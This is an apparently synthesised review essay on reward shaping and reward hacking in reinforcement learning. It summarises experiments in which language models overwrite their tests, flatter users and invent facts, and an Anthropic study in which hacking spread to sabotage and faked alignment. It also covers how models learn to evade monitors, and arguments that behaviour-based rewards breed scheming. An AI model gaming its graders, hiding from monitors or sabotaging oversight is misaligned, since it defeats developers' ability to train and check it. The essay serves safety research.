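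Shaping the reward can also be harder in practice than changing the environment. Banihashem and colleagues considered a designer who wants an agent to avoid certain actions and still do well on the original reward. A large enough penalty on each forbidden action would keep the agent from taking it, but the designer wants to change the reward as little as possible. They proved that even approximating the smallest sufficient change is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems in general. The designer has to choose among the permitted policies, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. A designer who can delete the forbidden actions doesn't need to do this search.

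Keeping the distinction between shaping and environment choice also makes auditing easier. Developers can log a shaping term separately and measure its effect by retraining with its weight set to 0. They can also rescore old rollouts with a repaired hidden grader to see which results would have changed. Neither procedure shows what a model would have done with different tools or messages, so developers need new rollouts to test that.

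Treating reward and environment separately can lead designers to optimise one and neglect the other. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* argues that shaping several parts at once is a hard optimisation problem, since the best choice for one part may depend on the others. Some methods don't fit the division between reward and environment. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of hierarchical learning, where a high-level agent receives the true reward and sets learned rewards for lower-level agents. Designing such a system involves defining several decision problems and modelling their rewards at the same time.

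The labels can also mislead people who read about a trained model. A company could truthfully say that it used no reward shaping even if it got the same updates by editing its graders, or that it left the reward unchanged even if it doubled the number of tasks that favour a particular behaviour. To judge either claim, a reader would need to know which scores, experiences and updates the developers changed, and what standard they used to evaluate the result. For a language model, the full description that Knox's group wanted from driving research would also have to cover task selection, tools, prompt instructions, the grader version and the rules for discarding rollouts.

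## The same fault corrected by penalty, by filtering and in the environment

In theory, a penalty for cheating and a repaired grader can give a model the same update. To compare them in practice, a few research groups have trained models repeatedly on tasks with one known loophole, correcting the fault in a different way each time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the fullest comparison. The first of the project's several versions, from December 2025, tried the widest range of corrections.

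### A model that can replace its own tests

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. It trained with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for coding interviews. A program earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more if a test function reported success. The model could exploit a loophole by defining its own function with the same name, which then replaced the real tests. The prompt included the function's name but did not mention that the model could replace it.

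Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. With the loophole left open, it discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it hacked in 79 per cent of its answers to test problems, and in another 14 per cent it wrote a correct program but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained with the loophole closed almost never hacked. Closing the loophole kept the model from learning the cheat, though blocking a cheat may not teach a model to refrain from it.

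The other corrections left the loophole open. A penalty took away the 3 points from any rollout that a monitor flagged, so a detected hack earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure. Filtering dropped flagged rollouts from the update. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that presents the hack as acceptable, then remove it afterwards. This changes neither the tests nor the score. The team ran each correction three times with different random seeds.

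| Correction | Monitor | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Loophole closed | None | About 0% |
| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% |
| Penalty | Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% on average; one run of three hacked |
| Penalty | Probe | 0% |
| Screening | Probe | One run of three hacked |
| Penalty | Judge model | No run above 20%, but less coding skill |
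| Screening | Judge model | Two runs of three hacked |
| Inoculation prompt | None | From low to almost complete, depending on the run |

The perfect monitor was possible because the researchers could run the real tests. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

Screening with a perfect monitor still left 0.9 per cent because some correct programs also replaced the tests. These programs solved the problem, so they did not count as hacks, and the update reinforced both the solution and the test replacement. A penalty directly discouraged hacks, and the model replaced tests less often, even in correct programs.

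### Why the corrected models solved more problems

With a perfect monitor, the penalty and filtering both produced models that were better at programming than those trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers. The four-rollout calculation suggests that a perfect penalty should do no better than a repaired hidden grader, since a hack earns 0.5 under either.

One explanation the team offered is that the model trained without the loophole also wrote something like a fake test function, under names nobody was looking for and with no monitor to discourage it. Another is that hacking tends to accompany poor reasoning, so acting against hacks also removes careless work. This second explanation fits screening better than the penalty, because a penalised hack scores no worse than any other failure.

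The experiment changed the prompts as well as the reward. They mentioned the test function in every run except those with the loophole closed. With three runs per correction, chance could also have contributed. The result shows that a model can learn to program well while a loophole stays open, but it is weak evidence that penalising the use of a loophole is better than closing it.

### What false alarms cost

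Real monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. The researchers imitated this by reversing a random share of the perfect monitor's verdicts. If the monitor is right with probability a, a hack earns 3.5 − 3a points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns

0.5 + 3q − 3(1 − a)

so honest work pays better when

q > 2(1 − a)

With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a hack earns an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt averages 1.25 if 35 per cent of attempts succeed. The two averages are equal at a 20 per cent success rate, which is roughly how often Qwen3-4B solved its training problems at the start, so the margin was small. One of the three runs with this monitor ended in hacking. In that run, an honest failure earned 0.5, less than the average hack, so training favoured hacking on problems the model couldn't solve.

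A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average hack to −0.1, but a larger penalty also makes each false alarm more harmful. Suppose one of four honest attempts passes, with scores of 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the monitor wrongly flags one failure and subtracts 3, that attempt's score falls to −2.5, and the advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then pushes the model away from the flagged program as hard as it pushes it towards the correct one, even if the flagged program was one line from working. Screening out that attempt leaves advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so the false alarm does little damage. If the monitor instead flags the success, either correction leaves only equal scores, and the model learns nothing from the group.

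The experiments matched this reasoning. Less accurate monitors left models with less coding skill, and when monitors were equally accurate, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones. The judge caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks, but it also flagged so much honest work that its accuracy during training was only about 50 per cent.

Screening was gentler but less reliable. Hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screened runs and only one penalised run. In one of those screened runs, the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed made up a much larger share of the rollouts the model learned from.

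### Monitors that have not seen the loophole

The team had trained the December probe on examples of this loophole and two similar ones, an advantage developers often lack. For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues trained the main probe on other datasets and gave the judge, now a larger Qwen model, only a general description of reward hacking. They also lengthened training to 400 steps and used ten seeds per condition. In this setup, penalties from either monitor failed to prevent hacking in most runs.

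Accuracy measured before training did not predict this, because models can learn to avoid detection by a monitor that affects their reward. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were 70 or 90 per cent accurate matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Four judge models were about equally accurate on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4 per cent of test problems, and those trained with the standard judge solved 12.7 per cent.

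Weak penalties, and monitors that rarely flagged anything, did not stop hacking at all. Stronger penalties stopped it more often, but with the strongest setting, a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving almost no correct answers. *IR³* (2026) splits a reward into a clean part and a part that rewards hacking. It lists a method that sets a limit on hacking and adjusts the penalty's weight during training to enforce it. It also describes a form of filtering in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the most clean reward and least hacking.

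Wong and colleagues recommend screening instead of penalties when the monitor is a probe, but in December a probe had worked better with a penalty. The probes differed, so both results can be right. In the later experiments, screening had no advantage when the monitor was a judge model. Developers need to know how their monitor tends to fail before they can choose between a penalty and screening.

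### Easier problems

Developers can also leave the loophole open and replace some of the hard problems with easier ones. Wong and colleagues built three datasets of the same size, on which the untrained model's success rate was 20, 38 or 49 per cent. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set led to hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending training on that set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the delay doesn't fully explain the lower hacking rate.

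GRPO's arithmetic may explain why this works. A hack earns the same reward however many honest attempts succeed, but its advantage shrinks as more of them do. In a group of 16 attempts with one successful hack, the hack's advantage is 3.87 if every honest attempt fails, 1.73 if three of the other 15 succeed honestly, and 1 if seven do.

Easier problems also reduce the accuracy a monitor needs. By the break-even formula above, a monitor must be right more than 90 per cent of the time at a success rate of 20 per cent, but only about 76 per cent at a success rate of 49 per cent. Changing the data and improving the monitor can therefore substitute for each other to some extent.

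*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. From the first steps of training, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they wrote real checks that their own programs failed. They went back to honest attempts for a while, but these rarely succeeded, and the models returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that any program would pass. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over, so a shortage of honest reward seems to contribute to hacking separately from the difficulty of the problems.

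### Medical answers and biographies

Test overwriting is easy to define, and developers can block it with a file permission. Other hacks are harder to separate from the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the project's ICLR 2026 version, added a medical task in which a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. The model learned to flatter patients even though correct answers earned twice as much, presumably because agreeing is easier than diagnosing.

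A third task, writing biographies of famous people, rewarded the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the overall quality. The model learned to include many invented facts because the gain in detail outweighed the loss in accuracy.

Wong and colleagues applied the lessons of the coding experiments to both tasks. They made the monitors flag more rollouts, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or combined a probe with screening. On the medical task, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without reducing performance. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 points but reduced performance by 1.2 points. Both reduced hacking to the rate seen in training without the faulty reward.

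Results on the biographies were less even. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points and suppressed it fully, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 points, because it detected only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged in training. The easier data and the screening slightly weakened that probe's correction. An earlier ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that hacking fell from 70–100 per cent to 0 on the two tasks. Those percentages probably refer to training runs instead of answers, and the full paper claims a return to pre-training levels only for some of the interventions.

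### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In all of these experiments, success meant less hacking on the task itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it hacks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through invented documents added to its training text or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking.

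The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected, and its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened at about the same time. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The researchers had not trained it to do any of this. They argue that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to see itself as a cheat becomes more likely to behave badly in other ways.

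Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Three other measures were more effective. One was to prevent the hacking, which also prevented its spread. Developers can do this by changing the reward to penalize detected hacks or by repairing the environment. Another was to make the safety training more varied, which changes the training data.

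The third was inoculation prompting, in which a line in the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable. Misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time. The grader still rewarded the same programs, but because the model had permission, hacking now meant following instructions instead of defying them.

This looks more favourable than the result for Qwen3-4B, where inoculation protected inconsistently and the prompt that reduced hacking most also reduced coding skill the most. But the two studies measured different things. Wong's team tested whether the model would still hack after training, once the instruction was gone. They did not test for wider misalignment, which was the subject of Anthropic's main result. Inoculation alone gives little assurance that a model won't cheat on its tests, but developers who expect to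 miss some hacks may want it as a second line of defence.

### Corrections that use the model's internals

A monitor need not be a separate judge. Wu and Tang's method, advantage modification, scores each rollout by how strongly the model's internal activations resemble those for taking an illegitimate shortcut. To find this pattern, they used pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, for example, a worker closes support tickets without fixing anything in order to raise a score, or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence gives a direction, and a rollout's shortcut score s measures how far its activations point that way. The method standardises the score within each group,

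z = (s − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and, for rollouts with z above 0, replaces the reward r with

r′ = r × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

Despite its name, the method changes the reward before GRPO computes advantages, so it is shaping in the broad sense. A hack that earns 3.5 points and has z = 1 ends up with 0.94 points if α is 1, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. If α is 2, it ends up with −1.62, less than an honest failure. This difference may explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent.

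The table gives Phi-4-mini's results. The researchers measured hacking with the tests open to rewriting and coding skill with the tests protected.

| Training | Hacking (%) | LeetCode problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no correction | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 8.1 |
| Advantage modification | 24.9 | 12.0 |
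| Loophole closed | 2.5 | 15.2 |

Llama's results follow the same order. Qwen3-4B hacked 79.0 per cent of the time without a correction and 18.1 per cent with advantage modification. On these models, closing the loophole worked better on both measures than any correction that left it open. Wu and Tang say that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method, and they present the open tests as a way to study hacking.

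Parts of the method need clarification. With α at 2, the formula removes the reward of any rollout with an above-average shortcut score, including honest solutions. Yet when Phi-4-mini was trained this way without a loophole, it solved 15.0 per cent of problems, almost the same as with no correction. One passage takes the score from the model's state at the end of the prompt, which would be identical for every rollout in a group and would leave nothing to penalise. Elsewhere the paper describes scoring each rollout's own activations, which would work.

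Another 2026 method changes neither the reward nor the environment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes prompt KL regularisation, which uses the fact that a language model makes a prediction at every word it reads as well as every word it writes. Unlike the usual drift penalty, it compares the model with its frozen copy only on their predictions within the prompt:

loss = usual training loss + λ × (average KL divergence over the tokens of the prompt)

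The model can still change how it answers, but the penalty discourages changes in how it represents the task. Because the model doesn't choose the prompt, the penalty can't reward or punish anything the model does, so it is not a shaping term even in the broad sense. On three tasks, the penalty kept hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under ordinary training, with equal or better accuracy. In a separate experiment, transferring prompt activations from one model to another could transfer or reduce hacking, which supports the idea that how a model represents the task affects whether it hacks.

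### From one known loophole to production training

Small models make it practical to repeat this kind of experiment. One of the December runs took about three hours on four graphics processors, so the team could repeat each condition. They found that the same correction sometimes works with one seed and fails with another, which they could not have seen from a single large run. Using a known loophole also lets researchers label every hack correctly, which they need to do to measure what a monitor misses.

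Developers of large models rarely have either advantage. Their environments may contain many different loopholes that no one has found, and without correct labels they can't build a perfect monitor or measure how accurate a real one is. Wong and colleagues note that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that their findings still need testing in production environments. Anthropic's study did use production environments, though with a model that had been told about the hacks in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' activations in tasks with tools and long contexts, which are also closer to ordinary use. They report much less hacking with little loss of capability, and the activation directions they extracted from coding tasks also worked in other domains.

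Companies combine several of these corrections. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend cleaning training datasets with AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise hacks. They also say that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Leaving that reasoning out of the reward is meant to keep it useful to monitors.

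That rule is harder to follow than it sounds. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, although the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now checks during training, as well as before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

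## Whether a shaped reward gives a system the intended aims

Most of the experiments on test tampering counted hacks on programming problems much like those used in training. A low count shows that the correction worked on those problems, but it doesn't show why the model stopped cheating or what it will do on other tasks.

A shaped reward can change a model's behaviour on its training tasks, its behaviour on new tasks, and the aims behind both. An aim here is an outcome that a system keeps working towards even when its circumstances change. Researchers can measure behaviour, but they usually have to infer aims from it. A coding model that no longer tampers with its tests might also leave a user's files alone, or it might only have learned to avoid redefining one function. If it leaves the files alone, it may be trying to do what the user wants, or it may expect someone to check.

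### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

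This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal. It differs from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a faulty reward, because the reward here was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour learning either one. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. With those levels included, an agent that always goes right loses at most 10 points on one level in 50, or 0.2 points per level on average. Even when trained without those levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not learned to ignore the coin completely.

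Going right and going to the wall also produced the same behavior in training, so the researchers made the wall permeable to tell the two aims apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, which predicts returns, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy and the critic had learned different wrong aims from the same correct reward.

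In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of earning reward.

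A shaping term that rewards only outward behaviour could not have fixed CoinRun on the original levels, because an agent that always ran right would also have received any bonus for reaching the coin. The designers needed different levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies choosing levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. If the coin is placed randomly on 2 per cent of levels, always going right reduces the average return so little that imperfect training may not correct it, but the agent's regret is the full 10 points on any level where it misses the coin. The paper proves that approximately minimising the worst expected regret prevents the wrong goal from persisting, which approximately maximising the average return does not guarantee. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than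 training on ordinary random levels, though they didn't always find the policy required by the theory.

The evidence from language models is less direct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relays the conjecture that it did so because it had learned to be helpful in general from a reward that was correct on its training prompts. Nobody showed that the reward was correct, so the example is speculative.

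EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured how a learned tendency carries over to new tasks, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised hacking much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. So what a model learns depends on the model as well as the training signal. But both this experiment and the Anthropic study in which cheating spread to sabotage taught models to hack, so neither shows a correct reward producing a wrong aim.

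### Reward as reinforcement

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is best understood as a signal that changes an agent's network, and that designers shouldn't expect the agent to adopt the reward as its goal. This would explain how an agent can end up pursuing something other than its reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them. Later the robot works out that the button produces the reward. It could seize the button, but it decides using the habits it already has, which are about rubbish and give it no reason to want the button.

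Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. He expected reward to become at most a secondary motive for most trained agents, and he answered two arguments to the contrary:

- Training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it did not produce animals that aim to maximise it.
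- Some theorems prove that a learner converges on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that they assume far more exploration than a real agent can do. A person who has never tried an addictive drug isn't forced to seek it out by the reward it would give.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as PPO.

Turner says practitioners usually treat rewards as statements of how good each state and action is, and he mentions reward shaping as the most prominent exception. A progress bonus isn't such a statement. On his view, designers should ask both which policy is best under R + F and which computations the bonus will strengthen.

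Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback, and progress bonuses are designed to provide frequent feedback. Giving the key-collecting agent a bonus for each key would have directly reinforced the habit that later misled it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the wider problem that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

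A potential would avoid part of this problem, since by the end of the episode the agent would have to give back the reward it got for holding a key. But the theorem about potentials concerns the best policy in an environment, and an agent can follow that policy for several reasons. If a robot is trained only in corridors with the charger at the right-hand end, "go right" and "go to the charger" are both optimal, with or without a potential. The theorem doesn't determine which one the robot will follow when the charger is on the left.

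### Whether capable systems come to pursue reward

Several researchers disputed Turner's conclusion in the comments on his essay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that once a system understands the world well, "do what I expect to lead to reward" will get more reward than "try to complete the task", so training will tend to select the first strategy. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences in reward may be enough for this to happen. If people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what will please the raters.

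Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, took an intermediate position. He thought an agent might or might not come to pursue reward, depending on what it learned early on. An agent that already cares about the task might deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims. The details of a training algorithm can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward than another.

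*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's main claims but focuses on the developers of these systems, who select for high reward. Even an agent with no interest in reward could be the product of a long search for whatever earns the most of it.

Later work tries to identify when reward-seeking would emerge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that it is a plausible outcome because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about how high reward would serve another purpose. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and with enough diversity it can dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

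As a rough example, if 1,000 successful rollouts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, habits specific to one kind are involved in only 10 rollouts, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. This possibility, which Turner's essay had also raised, complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where more varied levels helped the agent learn the intended goal. Variety can eliminate a proxy that works only on some tasks, but aiming for a high score works on every training task. The result in *Physics of RL* comes from a simplified model, so it is a hypothesis to test on real systems.

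Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He still distinguishes it from most of the cheating observed so far, in which models find unintended solutions to tasks. A model that overwrites its tests may be trying to make the task look finished rather than to increase the reward that the training algorithm receives.

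### Two readings of a penalty

A penalty for cheating creates an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun. In the December 2025 post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are identical as reward functions because an undetected lie cannot trigger either one, even though the first sounds much better.

Suppose a monitor flags every rollout in which a coding model tampers with its tests, and no others. The rules "do not tamper" and "do not do what gets flagged" then lead to the same actions and rewards throughout training. Increasing the penalty doesn't help separate them, since a model following either rule avoids it.

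The effect of a monitor's mistakes depends on whether the model can predict them. If the monitor misses hacks at random, as the simulated monitors did in the experiments by Wong's group, the model can't tell which hacks will succeed. But if the monitor misses only the hacks in very long programs, a model that learns this can earn the full reward every time it hacks in one. The rewards then favour the rule "avoid being flagged" over the rule "don't tamper". This difference may help explain why the simulated monitors matched or beat real ones that were at least as accurate.

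Researchers can find out which rule a model has learned by separating the cues that appeared together in training, as Langosco's group did with a permeable wall.

| Test situation | If the model has learned "do not tamper" | If it has learned "do not get flagged" |
|---|---|---|
| The model has good reason to believe that no monitor is running | It still doesn't tamper | It tampers when that helps |
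| It can use a form of tampering that it knows the monitor misses | It avoids it | It uses it when honest work fails |
| It learns that the monitor will wrongly flag a useful, legitimate step | It takes the step | It avoids or disguises the step |
| It finds a description of the monitor's rules | It still doesn't tamper | It tampers in ways that the rules don't cover |

For the test with a legitimate step, researchers should choose a step that the monitor did not penalise during training. Otherwise, even a model that had learned not to tamper might avoid the step because of the earlier penalties.

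Tampering when the monitor is off would be strong evidence that the model has not learned the aim "do not tamper". Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model might suspect that researchers are still watching, might not know how to exploit the opportunity, or might have learned a narrower rule, such as not redefining one particular function. Researchers can check for a narrower rule by giving the model other ways to cheat, including some that the monitor would catch.

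The number of trials also limits how low a rate of tampering a test can detect. If a model doesn't tamper in any of 300 independent unmonitored trials, its true rate of tampering could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would complete all 300 without tampering about 5 per cent of the time. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the test.

### Byrnes's case against rewards for outward behaviour

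In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's outward actions or the state of the world, as game scores, hand-written penalties and ordinary reward models do. He predicts that a sufficiently capable system will learn to avoid getting caught misbehaving, and argues that all behaviorist rewards eventually lead to scheming, in which a system pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do serious harm.

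Byrnes argues that because no monitor catches everything, training will sometimes reward a system for breaking a rule unnoticed. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, but reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. He doesn't expect a system to learn the first rule just because it is simpler, since game-playing agents can already learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost is blue.

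Developers could set traps, giving the system apparent chances to misbehave and penalising it for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, but will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes supports using traps to check a system's behaviour, but he doesn't think they can give it good aims.

One reader objected that a monitor only has to be good enough that the system can't systematically exploit its mistakes. Random errors support this objection, at least if the model can't predict them. Byrnes replied that his claim is about what the system would want to do if it were confident it wouldn't be caught, whether or not it ever gets that chance.

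His argument is mainly about future systems that learn and plan in a brain-like way. He doesn't think current reinforcement learning from human feedback produces such schemers, because it is comparatively weak and most of a language model's abilities come from pretraining. He is more concerned about heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has already produced models that lie and cheat.

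### Human social instincts as a model

In his December post, Byrnes calls for a research field devoted to reward function design. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward much more than what it finds rewarding.

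Byrnes regards people as a promising example because the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, also leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. A person can feel bad just from thinking about a friend's suffering, even if the friend is far away and nobody is watching. Byrnes believes the brain produces this response by interpreting its own internal states. He also suggests that the circuits involved learn mainly when other people are physically present and stay fixed otherwise, so people don't learn to stop caring about friends they can't see. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that need much more experimental evidence.

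The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a penalty based on its internal activations, like the probes in Wong's experiments. Such a penalty could in principle distinguish "do not tamper" from "do not get flagged" even when both lead to the same action. But the model could learn to tamper without producing the activations the probe detects. Another reader made this point about imperfect rewards of this kind in general, and Byrnes partly agreed. He noted that curiosity bonuses also depend on a system's internal state, and his pessimistic argument applies to them too.

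In a discussion of the December post, Byrnes listed reward shaping among the ideas that belong in the field, along with curiosity and methods that infer rewards from human behaviour. He thinks researchers have considered too narrow a range of reward functions and need to invent new ones.

A commenter on that post doubted that even a much better reward function would be enough. The commenter argued that a very capable system that heavily optimises any single number in an open-ended environment will tend towards extreme solutions. Safety would also have to come from pretraining, constraints on the environment, tools for inspecting the system, and several objectives used together.

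Byrnes answers part of this objection. He agrees that searching through many reward functions is useless if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour, and he wants theorists to find a class that contains at least some good ones before anyone tunes the details. He cites human social instincts as evidence that such a class exists. He also accepts that no suitable reward function may exist for advanced AI, and says this would be worth knowing.

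The human example shows that a learning system with built-in rewards can come to care about others. It is weaker evidence about the effects of heavy optimisation, since people have limited abilities and live among others who can restrain them. No one has yet written the relevant human rewards as a program that researchers could test.
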